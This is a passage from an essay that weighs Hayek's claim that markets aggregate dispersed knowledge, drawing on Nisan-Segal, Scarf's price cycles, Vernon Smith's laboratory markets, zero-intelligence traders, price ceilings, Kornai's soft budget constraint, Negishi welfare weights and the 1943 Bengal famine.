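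Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, generalized this from efficiency to a large class of other social goals. For these goals, the way to verify a choice with the least communication is to give each person a set of options and check that the proposed choice is the best for them in that set.

Nisan and Segal's theorem supports Hayek less than it first seems to, because its prices need not be the simple kind found in shops. They may differ from one buyer to another and apply to combinations of goods rather than single items.

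Suppose a government is selling two radio licences for neighbouring regions. A national phone company would pay 100 for the pair but nothing for one alone. A local station would pay 60 for either licence and has no use for a second. The licences are worth most if the phone company gets both. But each licence must cost at least 60 to keep the station from wanting one, and the phone company won't pay 120 for the pair. So separate prices for the two licences can't produce the best allocation. The government also needs a price for the pair, and may have to quote the two bidders different prices.

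Three licences can form seven bundles, and thirty can form more than a billion. Nisan and Segal prove that if bidders might value the bundles in any way, finding the best allocation takes at least as much communication as listing one bidder's value for every bundle.

Even an approximate answer can require a huge amount of communication. With two bidders, a seller can always get at least half the possible value by selling everything as a single lot to whoever values it more. With forty licences, guaranteeing more than half would require the bidders to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing. A modern computer could send it quickly, but the bidders would first have to work out what the many possible bundles of licences were worth to them. Every ten additional licences would multiply the amount of data by more than 900.

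This is a worst case, and Nisan and Segal compare it to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system is perfect but not that all of them are useless. The problem is much easier for some kinds of goods. When goods are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, a single price for each item is enough, and bidders can find those prices fairly quickly. When the items are identical, finding the exact optimum can still take a lot of communication, but coming close takes very little. Tin is a favourable example for Hayek because one tonne is as good as another and tin has many substitutes.

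When people want goods only in particular combinations, a market can't generally optimize, in the literal sense of finding the best allocation. The same limit applies to anyone who has to learn what people want by communicating with them, including a planning office with an excellent computer. It is a real weakness of markets, but not a reason to prefer a rival that has to learn in the same way.

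### Prices that never settle

The welfare theorem describes an economy that has already reached equilibrium. Kirman (2016), in *Complexity and Economic Policy*, complains that economists have assumed, but never proved within their standard model, that people left to themselves will organize into a satisfactory state.

The obvious way to get there is to raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus, as happened with the tin. By the late 1950s, economists had proved that this works if there are only two goods, or if all goods are substitutes. No one had found a proper example of it failing until *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gave several.

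The simplest example has three people and three goods. Suppose Ann owns a unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. Ben owns a unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. Carla owns a unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. An auctioneer changes each price at a rate equal to the shortage or surplus of that good. The three markets clear only when all three prices are equal.

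Suppose bread starts at a price of 2, and cheese and wine at 1. Ann's bread is worth 2, so she can afford two-thirds of a unit each of bread and cheese. Ben can afford half a unit each of cheese and wine, and Carla can afford a third of a unit each of wine and bread. Together they want exactly one unit of bread, so its price stays at 2, even though that is twice the price of cheese or wine. They want 7/6 units of cheese, so the price of cheese rises, and only 5/6 of a unit of wine, so the price of wine falls.

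Once cheese costs more than wine, there is a surplus of bread and its price starts to fall. Eventually cheese costs 2 and the other two cost 1. The same thing then happens with wine rising, and then with bread, which brings the prices back to where they started. Scarf proves that they can never spiral inward, because this rule keeps both the product of the three prices and the sum of their squares constant. Here the product is 2 and the sum of squares is 6. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so the prices never become equal.

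Ann, Ben and Carla have unusually rigid tastes, but Scarf also found examples with more flexible ones and concluded that instability seemed fairly common. He suggested that real markets might be unstable in this way, that economists might have the wrong rule for how prices adjust, or that the combinations of tastes and possessions that cause instability might be rare. Kumar and Shubik (2004) gave some support to the idea that the rule is wrong in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, where they found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another. But average prices also circled in the predicted direction when people traded with one another in the laboratory experiment reported in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), so the cycles are not merely a product of Scarf's imaginary auctioneer.

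Scarf's examples are stronger evidence than the bundles against the claim that markets are optimizers. The best allocation in the licence example is hard for anyone to find, but in Scarf's example a person who knew everyone's tastes could work it out in a minute, and the price adjustments still miss it. *Scarf Instability and Production* (Fukiharu and Imamura, 2009) recounts how Scarf's work even led to a method for computing equilibrium prices. So whether a market moves towards an efficient allocation depends on the particular market, and we can't infer it from the welfare theorem.

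### Why prices cannot reveal everything

The canner needs only to react to the price of tin. Somebody else has to make the effort to find out that a mine is about to close. A trader might pay for satellite pictures or send an engineer to look at the pumps. If she learns that tin will soon be scarce, she buys some now, which pushes up the price before the mine closes.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that if information is costly and prices reveal all of it, there is no equilibrium. Suppose a trader pays for pictures of a mine and the price immediately reflects everything she learns. Other traders can then learn as much from the price without paying, so she can't earn her money back, and nobody would buy pictures. But the price would then contain no information about the mine, so a trader who did buy them could make a profit,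 and the problem would start again.

Grossman and Stiglitz avoid this problem by adding noise to their model. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one, whose supply varies at random, and can pay to learn part of what determines the risky asset's return. When its price is high, traders who haven't paid can't tell whether others have had good news or the supply happens to be low. The result is what Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium," in which the price reveals some of what the informed traders know but leaves them enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

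The model gives a formula for how much the price leaves out:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in the informed traders' knowledge that one could predict from the price, c is the cost of becoming informed, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The ratio n compares the variation in the return that traders can pay to learn about with the variation that nobody can know in advance. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, the price captures about 89% of what the informed traders know. If information costs twice as much, the price captures about 78%.

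The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and in this model the extra informed trading exactly offsets the extra noise. Grossman and Stiglitz suspected that their main conclusions held much more widely, but they could prove them only for this example, which makes special assumptions about attitudes to risk and how returns vary.

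This is a milder limit than Scarf's. Market prices may be better estimates than almost any individual could make, and they become more accurate as information gets cheaper, but they can't contain everything that anybody knows. Somebody has to be able to beat the stock market by roughly the cost of doing the research, or nobody would do the research. People who call the market superhuman because nobody can reliably beat it should add that qualification. Similarly, Hayek's trader can make a living from price differences between towns only because those prices are slightly wrong.

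### Hayek's objection to the standard

All these results compare markets with an equilibrium, which Hayek thought was the wrong comparison. In *The Meaning of Competition* (2016), a reprint of an essay from his 1948 collection, he complains that the modern theory of competition deals almost entirely with a state in which everyone's plans already fit together, when it should explain how they come to fit. Bowles quotes him from the same essay as saying that a seller under "perfect competition" can't advertise, undercut rivals or improve the product, so perfect competition means "the absence of all competitive activities."

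In the 1945 essay, Hayek accepted equilibrium analysis as a useful preliminary but held that it "does not deal with the social process at all." He thought it was enough for tin users to move in the right direction, even if they never reached the ideal quantities.

Liberty Matters (2017), an online discussion forum, published a defence of Hayek along these lines. The defence argues that critics who cite market failures misunderstand how he thought markets work and why he valued them, because he cared about discovery and adaptation over time rather than efficiency at a single moment. It also discusses a critique by Bowles, Kirman and Sethi under the heading of the "nirvana fallacy," the mistake of rejecting something real because it falls short of an unattainable ideal.

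This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that planning must be better because markets are imperfect. It is much less useful to someone who wants to cite markets as an example of superhuman optimization, because the first welfare theorem is about equilibrium. If equilibrium is the wrong standard, neither the theorem's favorable result nor Scarf's unfavorable examples can be used to judge markets. The remaining argument for markets is the evidence that real ones adapt to change better than the alternatives people have tried.

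Hayek also went beyond his own claim that people move in the right direction. Just after the tin example, he wrote that having one price for each commodity "brings about the solution" that a single mind with all the information might have reached. This is a much stronger claim because it is about the best outcome.

Even the weaker claim can fail. When bread costs 2 and cheese and wine cost 1, wine is too cheap compared with bread, and a surplus of wine lowers its price further. Everyone responds sensibly to the prices they see, but the price of wine moves away from the level at which all three markets would clear. Hayek could answer that real traders are more inventive than Scarf's auctioneer and might notice the cycle and profit by buying wine while it is cheap. In that case, price adjustments alone would not be enough, and the market would also need people who watch it and correct it.

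## Which features of a market make price feedback work?

In Scarf's example, every price responds to shortages and surpluses and the market still never settles. So price feedback needs more than prices that respond. A town with two bakeries has seven features that help:

1. People pay for what they ask for. A customer who has to give up $4 for a loaf asks for one only if she wants it more than anything else $4 would buy. If bread were free, she might take five loaves and feed three to the ducks, and the baker would learn little from her order.
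2. They can refuse. If the law made her buy a loaf every day, the baker couldn't tell from his sales whether she liked it.
3. Sellers who misjudge lose money. A baker who makes 200 loaves that nobody wants still has to pay for the flour, so he has to change what he bakes or eventually close.
4. Sellers have rivals. With only one bakery in town, a customer's alternative to bad bread is no bread.
5. Prices can move. If flour becomes scarce, a higher price leads people who are just as happy with rice to buy less bread, and it rewards anyone who can bring in more flour.
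6. Somebody outside the trade enforces the rules. The baker can't keep both the money and the loaf, and he can't burn down the other bakery.
7. People hold the purchasing power. If a glue company had all the money, the same flour would go into glue.

For most of the first six, economists have found or built markets in which the feature was missing or different.

### Traders who know only their own values

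Vernon Smith, an economist at Purdue University, began running experimental markets with groups of students in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports on ten of them. Smith gave each buyer a card with the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. In rounds of five to ten minutes, anyone could call out a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. A buyer and seller who made a deal dropped out until the next round, when everyone started again with the same cards. Economists call this a double auction because both buyers and sellers name prices.

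In the first market, the cards on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply would equal demand at a price of $2.00, and if the six buyers with the highest cards traded with the six sellers with the lowest, they would gain $7.50 in total. But Smith points out that the rules don't guarantee either result. The $3.25 buyer could buy from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on, so that all eleven pairs traded voluntarily and nobody gained anything.

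The students did much better than that. Their average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.02 by the third, and it stayed within three cents of $2.00 after that. A buyer with a card below $2.00, or a seller with a card above it, managed to trade in only one of the five rounds. Prices moved strongly towards the predicted level in eight of the ten experiments, even though the groups were small and no student could have worked out that level from her own card.

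Smith thought the result depended on traders being unable to collude and on every bid, offer and deal being public. Edward Chamberlin had published a similar experiment in 1948, but his students walked around the room and haggled in pairs, and only the prices of finished deals went up on the blackboard. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, write that his prices were volatile and that traders achieved only a fraction of the possible gains. However, Chamberlin ran a single round, so his students also had less chance to learn from their mistakes, which Smith thought mattered.

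Twenty years later, Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Markets as Economizers of Information*, since reprinted as Smith (2010). He coined the term "Hayek hypothesis" for the claim that traders who set prices themselves can realize the gains from trade even if each knows only her own situation and nobody directs the market. He found strong support for it, but asked whether it would hold outside the laboratory.

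Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022), in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, answer mostly with experiments that John List ran at sports card conventions. Professional dealers sat at their own tables as sellers, and collectors walked around and bargained with them, as they would on a normal day. List gave them cards like Smith's so that he could calculate the best possible result. Across three types of market with twelve buyers and twelve sellers, the traders achieved 90% of the possible gains on average, and 95% from the third round on. Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors admit that the usual threshold for calling a result large, 90%, is arbitrary. (Boettke and Albrecht are also committed defenders of Hayek.)

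These experiments test only part of Hayek's theory. Participants learn from a card what the good is worth to them, whereas Hayek thought people often find this out by taking part in the market. So Smith and List show that markets can use scattered knowledge that already exists, but not whether markets are good at discovering new knowledge, such as that people will like very hoppy beer.

### How intelligent do the traders have to be?

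Smith's students, mostly undergraduates, could remember, bargain and learn. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people with computer programs that chose bids and offers at random, which they called "zero-intelligence" traders. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes the design. Each market had twelve traders, and the programs picked whole numbers between 1 and 200. In one version they could pick any of these numbers, so a buyer might bid 180 for a unit worth 50 to it. In the other, buyers could not bid more than a unit was worth to them, and sellers could not ask less than it cost them. Gode and Sunder also ran the markets with graduate business students.

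Efficiency here means the share of possible gains that traders achieved. The random traders who couldn't make a loss reached about 99%, roughly the same as the students. The random traders who could make a loss reached at most about 90%.

The 90% efficiency of traders who will accept anything depends heavily on the numbers on their cards. In Smith's first market, the buyers' cards and the sellers' cards each add up to $22, so if everyone traded, the total gain would be zero no matter who traded with whom, and efficiency would be 0%.

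The restriction on losses helps because it makes traders' bids depend on their private values. A buyer who values a unit at 150 bids a random number between 1 and 150, or about 75 on average, while a buyer who values it at 50 bids about 25 on average. Since sellers trade with the highest bidder, units tend to go to the buyers who value them most, even though none of the programs is designed to win.

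Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or ability to learn. In a follow-up paper, *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), they looked at which market rules matter. According to Ladley, they list three ways for traders to lose potential gains. Traders can make deals at a loss, they can miss profitable deals, or someone who values a unit less can displace someone who values it more. Traders avoid the first problem if they have the judgement and the opportunity to refuse bad deals. Several rounds of negotiation reduce the second, and public bids and binding contracts help with the third.

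Details of a market's rules can matter a lot. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats the 1993 simulations and finds that their results depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about how the auction works.

Gode and Sunder had reported that random traders' prices converged to the level at which supply equals demand. But Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, show that the average price can be far from that level if the supply and demand curves are not mirror images of each other. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more than enough sellers to meet demand. Competition should then push the price down to 50. But the random sellers ask for anything between 50 and 200, so the average price stays above 50 however long they trade.

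Smith had put students in a very similar position. In his fourth experiment every seller's card read $3.10, and prices settled about 20 cents above that, even after he reduced demand. The students weren't playing for money, so a seller who sold at $3.10 got nothing. Smith then repeated the experiment with real money, including five cents for each completed trade. With that small incentive, every deal was at exactly $3.10 by the third round, a price that random traders can't find.

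Cliff and Bruten also built traders that were only slightly more sophisticated, using elementary machine learning to adjust their bids. Their results were significantly closer to those of humans than Gode and Sunder's traders' were. In a similar comparison by Gjerstad and Shachat, the standard deviation of prices in a typical round was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with simulated traders that used past bids to estimate which offers others would accept.

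Gjerstad and Shachat also have a more basic objection, which is that the ban on losses really describes the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Gode and Sunder describe the ban as a budget constraint that the market imposes, but a real market has no such rule. A buyer can bring $100 to a shop even if what she wants is worth only $50 to her. To stop her from overpaying, the organizers would have to find out what it was worth to her and confiscate the rest of her money.

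This objection seems right, and it matters for the comparison with AI. Enforcing the ban would take the information that Hayek said no central authority has, so the market's good results still depend on what the people in it know. Traders must know what things are worth to them and act on it, even if they have no strategy, no memory and no idea of how the market works. Sunder has since described the results more cautiously, writing in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that some important market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are, while others are sensitive to it.

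Random traders also do worse in the more realistic setting of connected markets. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that when Sunder and his collaborators let them trade in a series of such markets, they were significantly less efficient than people in comparable experiments. Hayek's tin example is about connected markets, since a shortage of tin spreads to its substitutes. So the simulations are most impressive in unconnected markets, which lack much of what he admired.

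Traders need more skill when a market's rules give them less guidance. List also ran his haggling markets with children under 13, who achieved 69% of the possible gains on average. Experienced young traders, who had traded more than twelve times a month for two years, achieved 89%. Inexperienced ones achieved about 49%, though he ran just two sessions with each group.

### Pooling what traders know

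Smith's students each knew what a unit was worth to them, but someone who buys shares in a mining company knows only some of the facts that determine the shares' value. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988), Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested whether a market could combine such partial knowledge.

In the experiment, traders bought and sold a security whose payout depended on which of three possibilities, X, Y or Z, had been drawn. If it was X, the experimenters told some traders that it wasn't Y and the others that it wasn't Z. Neither group knew the answer, but together they had enough information to work it out. If the market pooled their information, the price would end up the same as if everyone had known it was X.

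Price feedback worked when the security paid every trader the same amount. It also worked when payouts differed between traders but they could buy three separate securities, each paying only if one particular possibility was drawn. It failed when payouts differed and there was only one security, although standard theory predicted that all three markets would do equally well.

A likely explanation is that traders couldn't tell why the price was high. If everyone gets the same payout, a high price suggests that somebody has good news. If payouts differ, it might only mean that the buyers would get a larger payout than others. Having a separate security for each outcome solves this problem. Traders who know that the outcome isn't Y will sell the security that pays on Y, its price will fall, and everyone else can see that Y is unlikely.

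Hayek saw a great advantage in the fact that a canner can respond to the price of tin without knowing why it has changed. This works for the canner because it already knows what tin is worth to its business. But someone who uses the price to judge what a thing is worth needs to know why the price is high. So a market may be very good at dividing up tin but poor at pooling opinions about whether a mining company will succeed.

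### Refusing and going elsewhere

In his eighth experiment, Smith let only sellers name prices, as in an ordinary shop. Buyers could refuse an offer but couldn't bargain. Smith expected prices to stay above the predicted $2.25, and in the first round five buyers did pay between $2.69 and $2.80. The remaining buyers had lower price limits on their cards, so the sellers undercut each other to reach them, and the last three deals were at $2.35, $2.00 and $2.00.

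The buyers who had overpaid saw this happen, and for the next three rounds they turned down every high offer. The average price fell to $2.20 and then $2.12, which was better for them than the theory predicted. When Smith let buyers name prices as well, the average rose to $2.23 and then $2.29. Smith suggested that buyers may do well when only sellers name prices because the buyers reveal so little about how eager they are. He tried this with only one group, so the result might not hold in general. But it shows how buyers can keep prices down just by refusing offers when each seller is afraid of losing the sale to another.

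Price feedback may work with surprisingly few rivals. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a theorem from around 1980 about traders who submit bids and offers strategically. If at least two buyers and two sellers are active, the stable outcomes in which trade takes place are exactly the competitive ones. To see why two sellers might be enough, suppose two bakers each spend $2 to make a loaf. If one charges $4, the other can take all his customers by charging $3.90. The first can then charge $3.80, and so on until neither can go lower without making a loss. A field experiment with four sellers, who had three units each, reached 94% to 98% efficiency in every round.

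The theorem assumes that each seller acts alone. Two bakers can agree to charge $4 much more easily than two hundred can, which is why Smith's conclusion depended on preventing collusion.

Fishing villages in the Indian state of Kerala provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) uses weekly data on sardine sales at fifteen beaches between 1996 and 2001. Fish spoil quickly, and a boat had time to visit only one beach a day, so fishermen nearly always sold at their home beach. If several boats there had good catches, some couldn't find buyers and threw fish away, even when buyers a few miles along the coast were going home with nothing. Between 5% and 8% of the average day's catch went to waste.

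Mobile phone service then reached three parts of the coast at different times, so Jensen could compare beaches that had it with beaches that didn't yet. Fishermen started to call several beaches from their boats and take their fish where the price was best. The standard deviation of prices between beaches on a given day fell from 60% to 70% of the average price to 15% or less. The waste disappeared, fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and the price consumers paid fell by about 4%.

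There had always been buyers on other beaches, but they helped fishermen only once fishermen could find out about them in time to sell to them. Phones gave fishermen both information and a practical alternative, so Jensen's study can't separate the effects of the two. But because phones arrived in different places at different times, the changes are hard to attribute to the weather or a general improvement in fishing.

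People also need to be able to judge an offer to know whether to refuse it. Bowles gives the example of a loan, where the borrower knows how he will use the money and the lender does not. She can turn him down or go into business with someone else, but neither option helps her find out whether this borrower will be careful. Buyers have the same problem with anything whose faults appear years later.

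### Prices that cannot move

In Smith's fifth experiment, prices moved in the right direction when demand rose, but overshot. His traders, this time graduate students in economics, had settled very close to the predicted price of about $3.13. He then handed out new cards that raised demand and moved the predicted price to $3.45. The average in the next round was $3.68. Two sellers whose cards read $3.50 and $3.70 made sales in that round, although the other sellers could have supplied every buyer who should have been served. One round later, the average fell to $3.52 and those two sellers again sold nothing.

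If the law keeps a price down, the adjustment can't happen. Suppose four tonnes of tin are available to the canner, the solder maker and the toy maker from the earlier example, and the government holds the price at 35. The firms want seven tonnes between them, so something other than price has to decide who gets the tin. If the solder maker and the toy maker are first in the queue, each takes two tonnes and the canner gets none. The same four tonnes are then worth 220 to their users, compared with 340 at the market price of 65, so the ceiling has destroyed more than a third of the value.

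The firms could fix this by reselling. The canner would pay the toy maker 65 for a tonne. But many goods, such as natural gas piped to a house, are hard to resell.

The US government capped the price of natural gas from 1954 to 1989. When gas ran short, utilities tended to keep supplying homes that were already connected and turn away new ones. A family in a new house might have to heat with oil or electricity while neighbors who cared much less about having gas kept using it. In *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market for Natural Gas* (2011), Lucas Davis and Lutz Kilian used a statistical model of households' heating choices to estimate who would have chosen gas if it had been freely available. They estimated that sending gas to the wrong homes cost an average of $3.6 billion a year, which nearly tripled earlier estimates of what the ceilings cost consumers.

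That figure depends on their model, since nobody can observe what families would have chosen without the ceilings. But whatever the true figure, the utilities had no way to tell which households wanted gas most, because those households couldn't show it by offering to pay more.

Ladley describes laboratory experiments in which even price ceilings above the market price changed how people traded. In theory they shouldn't, because they forbid only deals that nobody needs to make. Economists thought people were adapting their strategies to the ceiling. But when Gode and Sunder repeated the experiments with random traders, which have no strategies, they found five of the seven effects again. A ceiling introduced after prices had settled had no effect on them. So the freedom to name prices that turn out to be wrong seems to matter most while people are still finding the right one.

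### Firms that cannot fail

Even an accurate price changes nothing if the people who see it have no reason to respond. In most of Smith's experiments, sellers couldn't lose money because they didn't have to produce anything until they found a buyer. In one pilot experiment, he instead made sellers decide at the start of each round whether to produce, and those who produced but didn't sell lost the whole cost.

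One of the eleven sellers, with a cost of $4.50, sold at a loss in the first round and stayed out of the second. By the fourth round, the sellers with costs of $5.00, $4.50 and $4.25 had all stopped producing, and prices were climbing towards the predicted long-run level of $4.50. However, losses did not drive out exactly the sellers with the highest costs. The seller with a cost of $4.25 had left, though it could have made money at $4.50, while a seller with a cost of $4.75 was still producing. Prices also took longer to approach the predicted level than in Smith's other experiments.

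The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied an economy in which this pressure was largely missing. In 1968 Hungary's socialist government stopped giving state firms compulsory production targets, and managers were supposed to look at prices and try to make a profit. This was much closer to a market than Soviet planning, but firms that lost money rarely closed. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), Kornai describes how the state rescued them with subsidies, tax concessions, easy credit or permission to raise their prices. He called the result a soft budget constraint, meaning that a firm could keep spending more than it earned and expect somebody else to cover the difference.

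Kornai and Ágnes Matits examined the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that profits after taxes and subsidies had little connection to profits beforehand. The state took money from the successful firms and gave it to the unsuccessful ones. A manager could therefore improve his results more by negotiating with the ministry than by cutting costs or pleasing customers. Firms also had little reason to use less of a material when it became expensive, so their demand for materials was almost unlimited and shortages continued.

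Hungary's experience is good evidence that showing managers prices and telling them to make a profit isn't enough to make price feedback work. It is weaker evidence about the role of losses, because Hungarian firms also had few rivals and the state still controlled many prices. Kornai couldn't change one of these features and hold the others constant, as Smith could in his classroom experiments.

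Losses might improve a market by removing bad traders as well as by motivating the rest. List found that experienced traders at the conventions earned more than inexperienced ones, which fits this idea. But when he varied the traders' experience, the market was least efficient when both sides were experienced. This may be chance, since he ran only one session of each kind. Or the traders who survive in a market may be those best at getting a good deal for themselves, which isn't always the same as making deals that benefit both sides.

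### What the experimenter supplies

Refusal, rivals and prices that can move have the most direct evidence, because researchers have compared markets with and without them, or before and after they changed. The evidence for losses comes from a small pilot experiment and from Hungary. The case for payment, outside enforcement and purchasing power rests mainly on reasoning, because experimenters usually supply all three.

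Smith's fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether payment matters, since prices reached the predicted level only once he used real money. But it was the sellers who changed their behaviour, and this feature concerns buyers who have to give something up. In most of his other experiments, students traded sensibly for imaginary profits, but they were in a classroom and gave up nothing by taking the cards seriously. Their behaviour doesn't show that shoppers would take only what they needed if everything in the shop were free.

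Experimenters have changed the rules of markets many times, but they have almost always enforced them. When one of Smith's buyers accepted an offer, the deal was final. List's traders also had someone enforcing their contracts. Without enforcement, a buyer could promise to pay $2.50 and then hand over $2.00, and the highest bid would no longer show who wanted the good most. A strong trader could also take the good by force, and neither competition nor the right to refuse a trade would protect its owner. This is why Miller, Peterson and Duettmann put so much effort into boundaries that even a very capable AI could not break.

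Smith also decided who had purchasing power. A student could bid up to $3.25 because Smith had given her a card with that value, and the market then served the students with high-value cards well. If he had dealt the cards differently, it would have served a different group just as well.

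## Whose wants do prices register, and which do they miss?

Outside Smith's classroom, people bid with what they own and earn, so a market responds more to some people's wants than to others'. Economists can use theory to calculate how much more.

### One dollar, one vote

Many different divisions of the same goods are Pareto efficient, including very unequal ones, so the first welfare theorem doesn't show whose wants count most in a market. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of income, the extra welfare she would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so rich people usually have larger weights.

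Suppose welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics. A 1% rise in wealth then adds about 0.01 to anyone's welfare, rich or poor. If Ann has $100,000 and Ben has $5,000, one more dollar adds about 1/100,000 to Ann's welfare and 1/5,000 to Ben's. Their weights are the inverses of these gains, 100,000 and 5,000. As Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out, each person's weight under logarithmic welfare is her wealth.

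Ann and Ben each buy bread until another dollar's worth is no better than a dollar spent on something else. Moving a dollar's worth of bread from Ann to Ben would then give him twenty times as much welfare as she lost. But after weighting, her loss is 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 and his gain is 5,000 × 1/5,000 = 1, so the weighted total stays the same. Moving a lot of bread would lower it, because each additional loaf moved would be worth less to Ben and more to Ann. So the market has already maximized the weighted total, even though the unweighted total could be much larger.

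Now suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for a dentist's last free appointment this month. Ann's tooth hurts when she eats ice cream, and the appointment would add 0.001 to her welfare. Ben's tooth keeps him awake at night, and the appointment would add 0.01 to his. The most each would bid is roughly wealth times gain, so Ann bids $100 and Ben bids $50. She gets the appointment, although he would have gained ten times as much. To outbid her, he would have to gain more than twenty times as much. (The exact formula for the bid is w(1 − e^(−g)), where w is wealth and g is the gain. It gives $99.95 for Ann and $49.75 for Ben.)

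A defender of the auction can reasonably reply that if Ben already had the appointment, he would happily sell it to Ann for $75, because he needs $75 more than he needs a dentist. So his real problem is that he is poor, and banning the auction wouldn't fix that. If Ann and Ben had $52,500 each and the appointment meant as much to them as before, she would bid about $52 and he would bid about $520.

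The second welfare theorem generalizes this reply. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) state it in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a perfectly competitive and complete market would reach any final distribution a society wants, given the right starting distribution of wealth. They call the market's result a form of alignment, but with a measure of welfare that gives little weight to people who start with little. A society that wants different weights has to change who owns what.

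Nobody chooses the weights in an ordinary market. Negishi starts with any set of weights, finds the best division of goods for those weights, and works out what each person's share would cost. If Ben's share costs less than he can spend, his weight goes up, and if it costs more, his weight goes down. Negishi proves that under some set of weights each person's share costs exactly what they can spend, so no weight needs adjusting, and that the resulting division is a market equilibrium. How much a person counts in a market therefore depends on how much they can spend.

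The claim that rich people count for more assumes that one can compare Ann's welfare with Ben's, which many economists refuse to do. Negishi's theorem doesn't require such comparisons. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the principle behind the market's weights as "one dollar one vote", in contrast to one person, one vote.

Economists also build Negishi's weights into models used to advise governments on climate change. Stanton (2010) explains that without the weights, maximizing global welfare in these models would require equalizing incomes between regions. The weights prevent this by holding the present distribution of income fixed, and Stanton argues that the resulting advice would be best only if redistribution were impossible. Equitable Growth argues that even then, a good government would count everyone's welfare equally when deciding how much to cut emissions.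 With logarithmic weights, a flood that destroys 1% of Ben's wealth counts for no more than one that destroys 0.05% of Ann's.

### Famine in Bengal

A person's wealth limits his bids most when he has almost none. A starving man would give everything he has for a sack of rice, but a clerk who wants to fill his pantry can easily outbid him.

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Sen (1981) argues that this happened in the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. Estimates of the death toll range from 800,000 to 3.8 million. Sen combined figures for rice harvests, grain imports and population, and where he had to guess, he tried to favour the view that food had run short. He still found that Bengal had about 9% more grain per head in 1943 than in 1941.

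Many people's ability to buy food had collapsed. Around the market town of Bolpur, rice cost more than five times as much in May 1943 as in December 1941, but a labourer's daily wage had risen by only 35%, so a day's work bought only 24% as much rice. People who sold goods or services to poor neighbours also suffered. By the summer a haircut was worth less than a fifth as much rice as before, presumably because hungry people put off getting one. Farmers who grew rice did not lose in this way, and subsidized food shielded much of Calcutta, so people there saw the famine mainly as an influx of destitute people from the countryside.

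Sen's figures for the food supply are controversial. In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, the historian Mark Tauger wrote that the 1942 crop had failed catastrophically and that Sen had treated forecasts as harvest data. Sen replied that he had never denied a small fall in the supply of rice. He argued that the war economy had greatly increased demand, so supply fell well short of what people were trying to buy, and those who had missed out on the boom starved.

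Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, also doubts that Bengal had enough rice. Even a normal harvest provided less than 2,000 calories a day per adult man. Officials believed that merchants and farmers were hiding large stocks, and searched for them in the summer of 1943. Thirty thousand temporary workers helped to search the countryside, and 2,850 officers inspected 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. They found almost no surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also fell less after the next harvest than one would expect if hoarders had been selling large stocks.

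If Ó Gráda is right, there was less rice than Sen believed, but which families went without still depended heavily on what they could pay. A labourer's wage lost about three-quarters of its value in rice whichever of them is right about the harvest.

Governments interfered constantly with the market during the Bengal famine, so it is not a clean test of markets. They destroyed or requisitioned boats so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them, which ruined many fishermen and made transport more expensive. They also let provinces block trade with one another. Neighbouring Bihar, for example, banned food exports without a permit. In early June 1943, a maund of rice (about 37 kilos) cost around 30 rupees in one Bengali market and around 6 in Larkana, in the province of Sind. Traders would normally have bought rice where it was cheap and sold it in Bengal. Officials in Delhi had planned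 for Bengal to get 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in the year from December 1942, but it got 44,000 in the first seven months. The war cabinet in London blamed hoarding and refused to divert enough ships to carry grain.

High prices gave traders a strong reason to bring rice to Bengal, but officials stopped them. Freer trade would probably have saved many lives. Yet prices were high only because somebody in Bengal could pay them. If everyone in the province had been as poor as the labourers, the price of rice might have stayed low while people starved, and traders would have had no reason to come. The labourers depended on their wages to buy food, so the same problem would arise in any economy where most people's wages collapsed.

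### An auction with invented money

If the problem is who has the money, one could keep prices but distribute money differently. Feeding America, a US charity, has tried this. It collects food from manufacturers and shops and distributes it to about 200 regional food banks, which pass it on to pantries and soup kitchens.

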